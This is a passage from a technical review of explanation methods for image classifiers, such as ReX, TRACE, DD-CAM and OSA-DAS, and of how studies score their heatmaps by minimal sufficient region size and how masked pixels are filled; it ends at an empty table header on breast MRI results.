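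Chockler and colleagues illustrate the effect of repetition with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person. After one start, the heatmap is crude. After ten, it has two peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100, the peak around the rear tyre dominates, although the other is still present. They extracted two regions from the heatmap after 30 starts. One is the rear tyre alone, and the other is the front tyre plus a small rectangle from the rear one, apparently because the front tyre alone was not enough to cause the prediction.

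The method assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues concede that this can fail, for example in images altered to fool the classifier, where irrelevant pixels may surround a decisive one. They say they have not met the problem in practice, but it would be hard to notice because the output does not show that a region was missed.

The number of runs provably grows at most in proportion to $2^s n N$, where $s = 4$ is the number of rectangles, $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of starts. For a 224-by-224 image and 20 starts, this expression is about 16 million, but the default settings need far fewer runs. If each round keeps one rectangle of average size, seven rounds reduce 50,176 pixels to fewer than 10, so 20 starts take about 2,000 runs. The final extraction takes one run per restored pixel, or about 1,500 to 2,500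 runs for a region covering 3 to 5 per cent of the image. By this estimate, extracting the region from the heatmap takes about as many runs as computing the heatmap.

ReX guarantees that the region it returns is sufficient, because the last run of the classifier confirms it. It doesn't guarantee that the region is inclusion-minimal. The last pixel added is needed, since the label was missing without it, but any earlier pixel could be superfluous. Chockler and colleagues say the regions are very close to minimal on real images. Their evidence is that the regions are small, and smaller than those from other black-box tools. That doesn't show they are close to minimal, because nobody has computed the minimum. A region covering 4 per cent of the image would still be twenty times too large if 0.2 per cent were enough.

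### Searching among regions of a fixed size

A heatmap of $n$ pixels gives the restoring procedure only $n$ regions to test: the top pixel, the top two, and so on. Gu and colleagues argue that the best region of a given size need not be one of these, even if the ranking comes from a careful search. Such a search is usually greedy, repeatedly adding whichever remaining patch of the image raises the confidence most.

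Suppose a classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.3 with only pixel $p_3$ visible, 0.1 with only $p_1$ or only $p_2$, 0.4 with $p_3$ and either of them, and 0.9 with $p_1$ and $p_2$. A greedy search starts with $p_3$, so it never tests $p_1$ with $p_2$, and its best two-pixel region has a confidence of only 0.4. No ranking of the pixels can give the best region at both sizes, because the best single pixel is not part of the best pair.

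Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, fixes the number of visible patches $k$ in advance and searches for the best set of that size. In their experiments with ImageNet classifiers, they divide each photograph into 64 patches. TRACE draws many random sets of $k$ patches, runs the classifier on each with the other patches masked, and keeps the sets that give the highest confidence. In the next round, it is more likely to draw the patches that occur often in those sets. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best set it has found.

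TRACE's search need not take more runs than a greedy ranking of all 64 patches, which takes 2,080, because its number of runs depends only on how many rounds and draws it uses. But there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 patches out of 64, so the search tries only a tiny sample of them. Gu and colleagues say that the result is the best set observed, not a certified optimum.

TRACE also fixes the region's size and maximises the confidence, whereas the minimal-size score fixes a stopping rule and searches for the smallest size. Finding a small sufficient region with TRACE would require running it for several values of $k$, and a failure at one value would not prove that no region of that size works. The patches limit the resolution as well, since each of the 64 covers about 1.6 per cent of the image on average.

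### Delta debugging

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) borrows its search from delta debugging, a software-testing method. Delta debugging starts with an input that crashes a program and repeatedly removes parts of it, as long as the program still crashes, until the input is short and easy to study. DD-CAM applies the same procedure to a classifier, removing parts as long as the label stays the same.

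DD-CAM removes units inside the network rather than pixels. In a convolutional network, these units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, the same grids that Grad-CAM combines. In a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the photograph into square patches, they are the 196 vectors that represent the patches at the input to the last block. DD-CAM removes a unit by setting its values to zero, then runs only the part of the network that comes after it.

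The search starts with all units and divides them into two groups. If the label survives without one of the groups, DD-CAM discards that group and starts again with the rest. If it can discard neither, it divides the units into twice as many groups and tries again. It stops when the groups are single units and the label depends on every one of them. Khadka and colleagues work through an example with eight units, of which the network needs only units 2 and 4:

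- Units 5 to 8 go first, because the label survives without them.
- Neither $\{1, 2\}$ nor $\{3, 4\}$ can go, so the search tries single units and discards unit 1.
- From $\{2, 3, 4\}$, the search can discard neither $\{2, 3\}$ nor $\{4\}$, so it tries single units again and discards unit 3.
- The label depends on both remaining units, so the answer is $\{2, 4\}$.

The result is guaranteed to be 1-minimal, meaning that removing any *single* unit changes the label. This is more than ReX guarantees, but it is weaker than inclusion-minimality, since removing two units together might preserve the label. As Khadka and colleagues acknowledge, the result also may not be the smallest set that preserves the label. On the four pixels, the same search would give a result that depends on how it numbered them. With the groups $\{p_1, p_2\}$ and $\{p_3, p_4\}$ in that order, it would discard $p_1$ and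 $p_2$ and end with $\{p_3\}$. With the order reversed, it would discard $p_3$ and $p_4$ and end with $\{p_1, p_2\}$, which is also 1-minimal but twice as large.

For $M$ units, the search takes on the order of $M \log M$ runs in favourable cases and $M^2$ in the worst case, or about 1,500 and 38,000 runs for 196 patches. Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut for networks such as ResNet-50, whose class scores are weighted sums of the averaged feature maps. For these networks, DD-CAM tests each unit once, in order, and discards it if the label stays the same. They argue that one pass gives the same guarantee because the units contribute independently.

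That argument seems to be wrong. Take a network with three units and two classes, in which the score for "dog" exceeds the score for "cat" by

$$-4 + 3a_1 - 4a_2 + 7a_3 ,$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 if not. With all the units active, the margin is 2 and the label is "dog". Without unit 1 the margin is $-1$, so the single pass keeps that unit. Without unit 2 it is 6, so unit 2 goes. Without unit 3, only unit 1 is left and the margin is $-1$, so unit 3 stays. The result is $\{1, 3\}$, but unit 3 alone gives a margin of 3, so unit 1 is now superfluous. It was needed only to offset unit 2, which the search discarded later. The contributions do add up independently, but whether the network can do without a unit still depends on which other units are active. Repeating the pass until nothing more can go would restore the guarantee at a modest cost.

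A minimal set of units also need not correspond to a small region of the photograph. In these networks, a feature map can respond to patterns anywhere in the image, and by the last block of a transformer each patch's vector contains information from other patches, so zeroing a unit doesn't hide any particular pixels. To get a heatmap, DD-CAM weights each unit in the minimal set by how much the class score falls without it, adds the weighted units and stretches the result to the size of the photograph. The guarantee applies only to the units, not to the highlighted pixels. Khadka and colleagues warn that the stretching makes the heatmap spatially imprecise.

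The DD-CAM experiments assess the heatmaps, not the number of units kept. They compare DD-CAM with seven methods from the Grad-CAM family on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks, using six scores averaged over three groups of networks. DD-CAM came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Of the six scores, average drop is the closest to a test of sufficiency because it measures the confidence lost when the classifier sees only what the heatmap highlights.

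| Type of network | Average drop, DD-CAM | Average drop, best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, single final layer | 0.139 | 0.151 (Recipro-CAM) |
| Convolutional, several final layers | 0.161 | 0.168 (Score-CAM) |
| Vision transformer | 0.083 | 0.138 (Recipro-CAM) |

The advantage is clear for transformers and small for the others. The 15 wins are also less impressive than they look, because one of the six scores is an average of three of the others, and some wins are by margins such as 0.3120 to 0.3113. On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's overlap with radiologists' boxes was 0.263, against 0.181 for the best competitor, but this overlap measures agreement with the radiologists, not which parts of the image the network needed. DD-CAM took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image on average, while Grad-CAM took a few hundredths of a second.

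## What comparisons of heatmap methods have found

Two research groups have compared heatmap methods by region size on large collections of photographs, and each found that its own method gave the smallest regions. Valois and colleagues introduced the minimal-size score in 2023, together with OSA-DAS, a form of occlusion. In 2026, Chockler and colleagues compared their method, ReX, with eight other tools. Some of the findings seem reliable, but the rankings vary between networks, and each group used a way of scoring that suits its own method.

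### OSA-DAS and plain occlusion

When plain occlusion masks part of a photograph, the class score may fall because the mask hid something important, or only because the network was never trained on such a picture. Networks are trained on rotated, recoloured and otherwise altered photographs, so OSA-DAS adds such alterations. It makes 32 randomly altered copies of each masked photograph and collects their feature vectors. Principal component analysis then finds the few main directions in which these vectors lie. OSA-DAS does the same for the unmasked photograph and measures the angles between the two sets of directions. Larger angles mean that the mask mattered more, and a pixel's score is the total for all the masks that cover it. OSA-DAS places its masks mostly where the gradient is large, which reduces the number it needs.

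Valois and colleagues tested four methods on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet with three networks: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B, and Swin-V2, a transformer that mainly compares patches within local windows. They ran the three older methods with Captum, an open-source library of heatmap methods. The table gives the average minimal-size scores, where lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-V2 | Average |
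|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSA-DAS | 0.137 | 0.346 | 0.210 | 0.231 |
| Occlusion | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.155 | 0.251 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.515 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.522 | 0.541 | 0.492 | 0.518 |

OSA-DAS has the best average, but its lead over plain occlusion comes entirely from ResNet-50. The two methods are practically equal on ViT-B, and occlusion is clearly better on Swin-V2. Without ResNet-50, occlusion would have the better average, at 0.249 against 0.278 for OSA-DAS. These averages depend heavily on the choice of networks, because there are only three, but probably little on the choice of photographs, because there are 50,000. The main text gives only the averages, and the figures for each network are in the supplement.

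OSA-DAS may do best on ResNet-50 because its developers experimented with its settings only on that network. They varied the number of masks, the number and strength of the alterations, and the number of angles. They judged the results by the difference between the insertion and deletion scores, divided by the minimal-size score. These experiments used 2,500 training photographs, so they shared no images with the final test, but both used ResNet-50. If the experiments guided the final settings, they gave OSA-DAS an advantage on ResNet-50 that it didn't have on the two transformers.

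Mask size is another possible reason. A note to the main results lists the same mask size for OSA-DAS and plain occlusion, but the detailed settings list masks of 64 by 64 pixels for OSA-DAS and 32 pixels for occlusion. If the detailed settings are right, the comparison mixes the effect of the new method with that of larger masks, which tend to produce smoother heatmaps. Running plain occlusion with 64-pixel masks would separate the two effects.

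Guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did much worse. Their six scores all lie between 0.49 and 0.54, although the networks differ considerably, so these heatmaps may rank pixels hardly better than chance for this purpose. Neither research group tested a random ordering, which would have shown what score chance gives.

### ReX and eight other tools

Chockler and colleagues applied the top-class rule to every tool's heatmap, restoring pixels one at a time. They tested ResNet50, ConvNeXt-Large (a newer convolutional network) and a vision transformer (ViT) with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They used photographs from a reduced ImageNet validation set, Pascal VOC 2012, ECSSD (complex scenes with human-drawn outlines) and their own Photobombing set.

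The comparison included Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE, integrated gradients and four other tools. KernelShap and GradientShap estimate Shapley values, which in game theory measure how much each player contributes to a team's result. KernelShap uses masking to estimate them, and GradientShap uses gradients. NoiseTunnel averages the heatmaps of another method, usually integrated gradients, over noisy copies of the photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

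The table gives the average share of the photograph in the ImageNet results, followed by the standard deviation across photographs.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.033 ± 0.035 | 0.169 ± 0.133 | 0.029 ± 0.024 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.049 ± 0.084 | 0.628 ± 0.203 | 0.034 ± 0.055 |
| LIME | 0.065 ± 0.097 | 0.225 ± 0.194 | 0.049 ± 0.071 |
| RISE | 0.103 ± 0.125 | 0.336 ± 0.233 | 0.062 ± 0.084 |
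| NoiseTunnel | 0.185 ± 0.213 | 0.390 ± 0.271 | 0.112 ± 0.161 |
| LRP | 0.275 ± 0.242 | did not run | did not run |
| GradientShap | 0.286 ± 0.270 | 0.387 ± 0.269 | 0.139 ± 0.183 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.406 ± 0.264 | 0.471 ± 0.251 | 0.341 ± 0.217 |
| KernelShap | 0.669 ± 0.247 | 0.548 ± 0.265 | 0.436 ± 0.286 |

ReX had the smallest average region in all 12 combinations of network and image collection, but its margin varied. On ResNet50 with the VOC photographs, ReX's regions averaged 4.3 per cent of the image, compared with 8.3 per cent for Grad-CAM, the runner-up. On ConvNeXt with ImageNet, the gap was only half a percentage point, or about 250 pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

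Grad-CAM came second on all four collections with ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and last on all four with ViT. The discussion of the ViT results lists Grad-CAM among the three best tools, but the figures contradict this. Most of the other tools also needed larger regions on ViT, and Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) use such differences to compare networks in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. The order of the tools changed because their regions did not all grow by the same factor. Grad-CAM's region grew by a factor of 13 and ReX's by a factor of about five, while KernelShap's shrank.

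Region sizes vary widely across photographs. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM's standard deviation is larger than its average, and since no region can be smaller than zero, a minority of photographs must have very large regions. For example, if Grad-CAM's region covered 3 per cent of the image for 95 photographs out of 100 and 41 per cent for the other five, its average would be 4.9 per cent and its standard deviation 8.3, almost exactly the reported values. Its region for those 95 photographs would still be smaller than ReX's average of 3.3 per cent.

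The real distribution is unlikely to be that simple, and ReX also has the lowest median in box plots over all four collections. Still, the example shows how much of ReX's lead could come from a few photographs on which Grad-CAM fails badly. Chockler and colleagues attribute the small lead on ConvNeXt partly to Grad-CAM's outliers. They don't report how often ReX's region is smaller than Grad-CAM's for the same photograph, which would help someone choose between a tool that is usually slightly better and one that rarely fails.

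### Running times

On the same graphics card, ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds to compute a heatmap, and RISE took about 10. The gradient-based tools took about 3 seconds, although the paper also describes Grad-CAM as essentially instantaneous. Restoring the pixels increased the total to about 6 seconds for ReX and about 4 for Grad-CAM.

Restoring takes longer when the heatmap is poor, because more pixels must be restored and the network runs again after each one. Grad-CAM needs about 2,400 runs to restore 4.9 per cent of a 224-by-224 image, and about 31,500 to restore 62.8 per cent, its average on ViT. ReX restored about 1,700 pixels on ResNet50 in about 2 seconds, and at that speed 31,500 would take well over half a minute. The 4-second time for Grad-CAM therefore probably applies to the convolutional networks and not to ViT.

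The times also depend on how many masked images the software sends to the network at once. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score*, a paper that introduces another masking method, reports that RISE took 50.8 seconds per photograph when it processed masks one by one and 4.2 seconds in batches of 100. This 12-fold difference is much larger than the gap between RISE and ReX. Valois and colleagues report only the total time for all their experiments, which was about a week on eight graphics cards.

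### Two results for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50

In one table, Grad-CAM needs 53 per cent of an ImageNet photograph on ResNet-50, and in the other it needs 5 per cent, but the two numbers measure different things.

| | Valois and colleagues | Chockler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap method | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Stopping rule | feature vector nearly matches | top class matches |
| Photographs | full ImageNet validation set | reduced ImageNet validation set |
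| Pixels restored per step | 1,568 | 1 |
| Average region | 0.532 | 0.049 |

The step size certainly matters, but not much here. Rounding up to the next step of 1,568 pixels adds less than 0.031, so it would normally turn 0.049 into 0.080 at most. (It could add more if the label came back briefly between two steps and the coarse procedure missed it.)

The choice of photographs also has a limited effect. Across the four collections that Chockler and colleagues used, Grad-CAM's average on ResNet50 ranged from 0.046 to 0.084. The averages for two sets of ImageNet photographs are likely to differ by less than that.

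The difference in stopping rules must contribute to the observed gap between the numbers. When the features match, the labels also match, except in near ties, so for a given heatmap the label matches no later than the features do, and usually earlier. How much earlier is unknown, because neither group ran both rules on the same heatmaps.

Guided Grad-CAM is the most likely cause of the gap, though nobody has measured its share. It multiplies Grad-CAM's smooth heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, which mostly marks edges, so restoring the top pixels produces scattered fragments of outline rather than a coherent piece of the object. Other results suggest that such fragments recover predictions poorly. Apart from KernelShap, the tools with the most finely scattered heatmaps in Chockler and colleagues' comparison were integrated gradients, GradientShap and LRP. On ResNet50, these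 three needed between 27 and 41 per cent of the image, while Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE needed 10 per cent or less. Valois and colleagues likewise say that Grad-CAM and integrated gradients focus too much on important pixels and too little on important regions.

Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 is the one combination of method and network that both groups tested, with scores of 0.522 and 0.406. These differ by a factor of 1.3, compared with 11 for the two versions of Grad-CAM. If the differences in rule, photographs and step size changed every heatmap's score by the same factor, nearly all of the Grad-CAM gap would come from using the guided version.

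But the stopping rule probably affects good heatmaps more than bad ones. Integrated gradients needs two-fifths of the photograph to recover the label, and by then the feature vector may already be close to its final value. Grad-CAM needs only a twentieth, when most of what the network normally detects is still missing, so it would need much more of the photograph under the feature rule. The scores for plain occlusion fit this account. Its heatmaps are smooth, much like RISE's, yet it needed a quarter of the image on ResNet-50 under the feature rule, whereas RISE needed a tenth under the top-class rule. So the guided version and the stopping rule may each account for much of the gap. Running plain Grad-CAM under the feature rule would separate the two effects.

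Even the results for integrated gradients aren't fully comparable. Valois and colleagues used 128 steps along the path from black to the photograph, while Chockler and colleagues kept the library's default number of steps. The weights of the two ResNets may also differ, since torchvision, which supplied both models, distributes more than one set.

### Scoring a method by its own procedure

ReX looks for small combinations of rectangles that keep the top class when everything else is masked, and the test then looks for a small set of pixels that does the same. LIME and RISE also run the network on masked photographs, but they use its confidence. A region that gets the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, like the small part of the washbasin in Kelly and Chockler's example, counts as a full success for ReX. RISE gives such a region very little weight. This difference helps ReX on a test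 that ignores confidence.

Chockler and colleagues have a good reply to the charge of circularity. They define an explanation as a minimal sufficient region, so it seems reasonable to judge tools by how small a sufficient region they find. A program designed to find short routes has no unfair advantage when programs are compared by route length. Each region must also produce the same label when given to the network, so a small region from ReX is not an artefact of ReX's own arithmetic. The circularity doesn't matter if the question is which tool finds the smallest region that keeps the label.

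This matters more if the result is meant to show that ReX's heatmaps are better in general. LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM were not designed to find minimal regions, and Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that extracting one is not a normal step for other tools. The extraction also only adds pixels and never removes unnecessary ones, a weakness that may affect some heatmaps more than others. Someone who wanted the smallest region from Grad-CAM could use the roughly 2,000 runs that ReX needs for its heatmap to remove unnecessary pixels from Grad-CAM's region. The published comparison doesn't show whether the resulting region would be smaller than ReX's.

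However, circularity cannot explain the whole ranking. Grad-CAM never masks anything, yet it beat LIME and RISE, which do, on both convolutional networks. A heatmap can evidently score well on this test even if the method that made it does not resemble the test.

OSA-DAS itself uses feature vectors, which gives it a similar advantage under the feature rule, but the evidence suggests that this advantage is modest. Plain occlusion uses only the class score, yet it matched OSA-DAS on ViT-B and beat it on Swin-V2. OSA-DAS also resembles the evaluation score's procedure less closely than ReX does, because it hides parts of a complete photograph, while the evaluation score restores parts of an empty one.

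The same pattern appears with measures other than region size. According to Gu and colleagues, methods that search by masking regions score best on insertion and deletion curves, which are also computed by masking regions. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* introduces both a method and a score. The method, the Metropolis-Hastings Explainer (MHE), searches at random for masks that leave the confidence close to its original value. The score, PNN, rewards a heatmap if masking its high-scored pixels lowers the confidence, masking its middle-scored pixels raises it, and masking its lowest-scored pixels leaves it unchanged. On ImageNet, an extended version of MHE had the best PNN on four of five networks, while RISE had the best insertion score on four of five.

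People with a clear idea of what an explanation should be will naturally use it to design both a method and a test, so none of this implies bad faith. But when a method leads on the score its own developers introduced and a competitor leads on an older score, which method seems better depends mostly on which idea of explanation the reader accepts.

### Heatmaps for one class and for the whole output

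Most heatmap methods explain one class at a time, but the class-agnostic OSA-DAS produces a single heatmap for everything in the feature vector. The feature rule therefore puts OSA-DAS's three competitors at a disadvantage. For example, it penalises a heatmap for "dog" that leaves out the bicycle beside the dog.

Valois and colleagues can reply that they also report scores from insertion and deletion curves, which have the opposite bias. They could add that a class-agnostic heatmap suits some users better. A developer who wants to know what a network has detected in a photograph may not want to choose a class first, particularly if the network's top class is wrong.

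Both points are fair, but they don't show how much of a low minimal-size score comes from being class-agnostic and how much from the altered copies and the angles. The supplement describes a method that could answer this. It is plain occlusion with one change, in that it scores a mask by the relative change in the feature vector,

$$r = \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x_{\text{masked}}) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert},$$

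and not by the fall in one class's probability. If this simple method did as well as OSA-DAS, the rest of the machinery would add little to the score. The results for the three networks leave it out. In the experiments on ResNet-50, OSA-DAS did significantly worse without the altered copies, which suggests that they do contribute something, at least on that network.

Chockler and colleagues' comparison largely avoids this problem because all nine tools can produce heatmaps that explain the top class, and a top-class rule is appropriate for those heatmaps. OSA-DAS would be at a disadvantage in that comparison because it would rank parts of the bicycle alongside parts of the dog.

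### Grad-CAM on transformers

Grad-CAM was designed for the grid of channels in a convolutional network. A vision transformer has a list of patch vectors instead, so using Grad-CAM on one requires choosing a layer and a way to turn the list back into a grid. A poor choice can ruin the heatmap, and both studies leave room for doubt about whether their choices were sound.

Valois and colleagues write that they applied Guided Grad-CAM to the last "BatchNormalization" layer of ViT-B and Swin-V2. They presumably meant layer normalisation, which both networks normally use instead. If they chose the final normalisation layer of ViT-B, Grad-CAM could not have shown which patches mattered. A standard ViT computes its class scores from one additional vector, the class token, and the patches can influence that token only through the attention steps inside the blocks. The final normalisation comes after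 the last of these steps, so changing a patch's vector there doesn't change the class score, and the gradient for every patch is exactly zero. But Guided Grad-CAM scored just as badly on ResNet-50, where the choice of layer was the usual one, so the layer can't be the only reason for its poor results.

Chockler and colleagues ran all tools with default settings and do not name the layer they used for Grad-CAM. The usual advice is to use the last convolutional layer. A ViT typically has only one convolutional layer, at the start, which converts each patch into a vector before the patches exchange information. A script that looked for the last convolutional layer would select this one. There is no evidence that this happened, but Grad-CAM's score of 0.628, worse than KernelShap's, is what one might expect from a heatmap with a technical fault.

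Other work makes it less certain that one group's software is at fault. Kelly and Chockler's results show the same collapse for Grad-CAM on another transformer, Swin_t, but their study shares two researchers with the earlier work and may well have used the same code. The supplement to *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score*, which is more independent, compares 14 methods on ImageNet by insertion and deletion scores. Grad-CAM ranked in the middle on ResNet50 but last on both scores on ViT. The paper attributes the instability of Grad-CAM and related methods to their need for a linear relationship between the last layer's weights and the network's output.

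However, the same supplement also suggests that transformers as such are not the problem. XGradCAM, a close relative that weights the channels differently, had the best deletion score of all 14 methods on that ViT, 0.117 against Grad-CAM's 0.306. With photographs of birds and with the VOC photographs, Grad-CAM itself tied for the best deletion score on ViT. A method that comes last on one collection and first on two others, with the same type of network, probably depends on details of the set-up that the label "Grad-CAM on ViT" doesn't capture. (Some caution is necessary with these figures too. In the ImageNet results for ResNet50, four methods with different formulas have identical scores to three decimal places.)

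Default settings may also put KernelShap at a disadvantage, because it estimates every feature's contribution from a limited sample of masks. If each pixel is a separate feature, a 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 contributions to estimate, and estimates from a small sample would be mostly noise. Grouping the pixels into patches, as LIME does, would make the task much easier. Chockler and colleagues conclude that KernelShap may not be a natural fit for explaining images, but their result could equally reflect the settings.

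These complaints have reasonable replies. Most people use a library's default settings, so testing with defaults shows the results they are likely to get. Tuning eight competitors by hand would give the experimenters many chances to favour one, even unintentionally. ReX also ran with its defaults, and it doesn't require choosing a layer, which is an advantage on an unfamiliar network. Valois and colleagues could also say that they left out methods designed for transformers because they wanted to compare methods that work on any network.

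These replies are convincing about convenience. But ReX's developers chose its defaults for image classifiers and small regions, while a general library needs defaults that suit many kinds of data. A user who takes the time to pick a suitable layer for Grad-CAM might get a much smaller region on ViT than 63 per cent of the photograph, and neither comparison shows how much smaller.

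## What to put in place of the hidden pixels

Grad-CAM's large regions on ViT may be due to poor heatmaps, but the network may also classify images with blank areas poorly. Every test that masks pixels has the same problem, because masking both removes information and creates an out-of-distribution image, and the change in output doesn't show how much each contributed.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, tested 14 heatmap methods, with a random ordering of the pixels and the output of an edge detector as controls. They used three image collections (ImageNet, pets and chest X-rays) and five convolutional networks, for 15 combinations. In the deletion test with a black fill, where lower is better, the random ordering averaged 0.302 and Grad-CAM 0.310. The difference is tiny, but the random ordering should have scored much worse because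 it contains no information about the image. It probably did well because it scatters black specks over the whole photograph, which may disturb a network more than one compact black patch.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise reports that deleting pixels, blurring them or filling them with the average colour often failed to separate genuine heatmaps from random ones. It also shows photographs that a ResNet and a ViT assigned to unrelated classes after randomly chosen pixels were changed in these ways.

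Tests that restore pixels seem more reliable than tests that delete them. A random ordering should rank last, but in the rankings by Nieradzik and colleagues it did so in only 2 of the 15 combinations for deletion. It ranked last in 11 when the test restored pixels to a black image, and in 12 when it restored them to a blurred one. This is somewhat encouraging for region-size scores, which also restore pixels.

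### How blank areas enlarge a region

A simple model shows how a network's dislike of blanks affects region size. Suppose that after restoring a fraction $k$ of the photograph, the original class leads its strongest rival by

$$e(k) - c\,(1-k),$$

where $e(k)$ is the evidence in the restored pixels and $c$ measures how strongly the fill pushes the network towards other classes. The label returns when this margin becomes positive. Suppose also that all the evidence, worth 2 units, lies in 5 per cent of the pixels, and that a perfect heatmap ranks those pixels first.

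If $c = 2$, the label returns as soon as that 5 per cent is visible, because the penalty is then only 1.9, but if $c = 4$, it returns only when half the photograph is visible. Both networks use the same pixels to the same degree, and the heatmap is perfect for both, but the second network's minimal-size score is ten times worse.

The penalty can also hide differences between heatmaps. With $c = 4$, a much worse heatmap that scatters the decisive pixels over its top 40 per cent also needs half the photograph, so it ties with the perfect one. Subtracting two scores for the same network still cancels the unknown minimum, as in an earlier example, but that minimum is now half the photograph, so a difference of zero doesn't mean that the heatmaps rank the evidence equally well.

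*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* interprets real region sizes similarly, suggesting that the size of a sufficient region is a good indicator of how robust a network is to out-of-distribution images, at least the kind that ReX produces. On this view, ReX's larger regions on ViT reflect the network more than the heatmaps. However, a penalty that depends only on the amount of fill can't fully explain the results, since KernelShap's regions were smaller on ViT than on ResNet50. The arrangement of the fill presumably matters too. ViT cuts the photograph into square patches, so it may react differently to scattered specks than a convolutional network does.

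### When the blank image already has the right class

If the classifier gives a completely masked image the same class as the original photograph, the explanation is empty under ReX's definition, but Valois and colleagues forbid empty regions.

In software, the two positions may give the same result. The published pseudocode for ReX adds the first pixel in the ranking before it runs the classifier, so it can't return an empty region. If adding that pixel doesn't change the blank image's class, the procedure returns that pixel alone, no matter which one the heatmap ranked first. Its score is 1/50,176 for a 224-by-224 photograph, the best score any non-empty region can get.

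With a black fill and 1,000 equally common classes, this affects about one photograph in 1,000. The problem is much larger in medicine, where a classifier may have only two or three classes. If a blank scan gets the label "healthy", every scan with that label gets a near-perfect score with every heatmap. These ties pull the averages of all methods towards zero. For example, if half of the scans tie and two methods average 0.10 and 0.20 on the rest, their overall averages are 0.05 and 0.10.

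An experimenter could avoid this by leaving out the affected images and reporting how many there were. They could instead switch to a fill that the classifier puts in a different class, but region sizes for different photographs would then depend on different fills.

### Retraining the network, or filling by interpolation

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to make masked images familiar to the network. The experimenter computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scored pixels with a constant colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the accuracy falls sharply, the heatmap must have marked useful pixels, since the new network was trained on images with the same fill. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) recounts that several heatmap methods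 performed close to random on this test.

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) objects that retraining changes the model's parameters, so the experimenter no longer evaluates the heatmap on the model it was meant to explain. In the wolf and husky example, the original classifier used only the snow, so a faithful heatmap marks the snow. If the experimenter removes the snow from all the photographs, a new classifier can learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy may then stay high, which gives the faithful heatmap a poor score. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels contain information that the remaining ones lack, and this depends on the images as much as on the network. ROAR also requires training a new network for every heatmap method and every amount of masking.

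ROAD ("remove and debias"), from Rong and colleagues in 2022, avoids retraining. It replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. When hidden pixels are adjacent, it solves a system of linear equations to find their values together. Filling pixels this way avoids the sharp edges that a constant fill creates. Rong and colleagues were also concerned that the outline of a masked area can reveal the class, as when a bird-shaped blank shows that the image contained a bird.

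Interpolation suits tests that hide a few scattered pixels, but it can make measurements of region size misleading. If a heatmap's top pixels form a regular grid of every sixth pixel in each direction, restoring them reveals only 2.9 per cent of a 224-by-224 photograph. But interpolating between them produces a blurred version of the entire picture, like an enlarged 38-by-38 thumbnail. The network may well recognise this, in which case the heatmap would get an excellent score although it contains no information about which part of the photograph mattered. A compact region doesn't have this advantage, because interpolation only smears the colours at its edge across the rest of the image.

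### Removing patches inside a transformer

Vision transformers allow a more direct approach, which needs no fill at all. In each attention step, a patch's vector takes in information from other patches according to weights

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where $s_j$ scores how relevant patch $j$ is. Attention masking sets $s_j$ to minus infinity for every hidden patch. The patch's weight becomes zero and the remaining weights still add up to 1, so the network computes its answer as if the patch did not exist. This has to happen at every layer. If the masking started late in the network, the patch's information would already have spread to others.

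Attention masking requires access to the network's interior and doesn't work on ordinary convolutional networks. It also limits the resolution to whole patches. More fundamentally, it removes the strange colours, but the input is still unusual, because a network trained only on complete sets of patches was never given just a twentieth of them. If every patch is hidden, the network still outputs some default class.

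### Four ways of hiding breast tissue

Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three fills on breast MRI scans. They used 1,022 samples from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge 2025, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split these by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier processes the two-dimensional slices of each scan with a vision transformer, then combines the slices with a second transformer.

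They tested seven heatmap methods:

- Last-layer Attention uses the weights that the class token gives to each patch in the final layer.
- Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how information flows through the network.
- Grad-SAM weights the attention maps by the gradients of the class score.
- Gradient Attention Rollout adds these gradients to Attention Rollout.
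- GMAR also combines gradients with rollout over several attention heads, in two variants that measure the size of the gradients differently.
- Grad-CAM treats the patches as a grid of cells.
- HiResCAM changes Grad-CAM by multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell, without averaging the gradients first.

The first two produce one heatmap for all classes, and the other five produce a separate heatmap for each class.

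Poolpol and colleagues masked patches in steps of 5 per cent and computed the area under the confidence curve. Scan intensities were standardised to an average of 0. The three fills were "black" ($-10$), "white" ($+10$) and the lowest intensity in the scan itself. Both black and white were outside the range of any test scan. The table gives the deletion scores for a random ordering and for the two leading methods, where lower is better.

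| How the patches are hidden | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | Best method's lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
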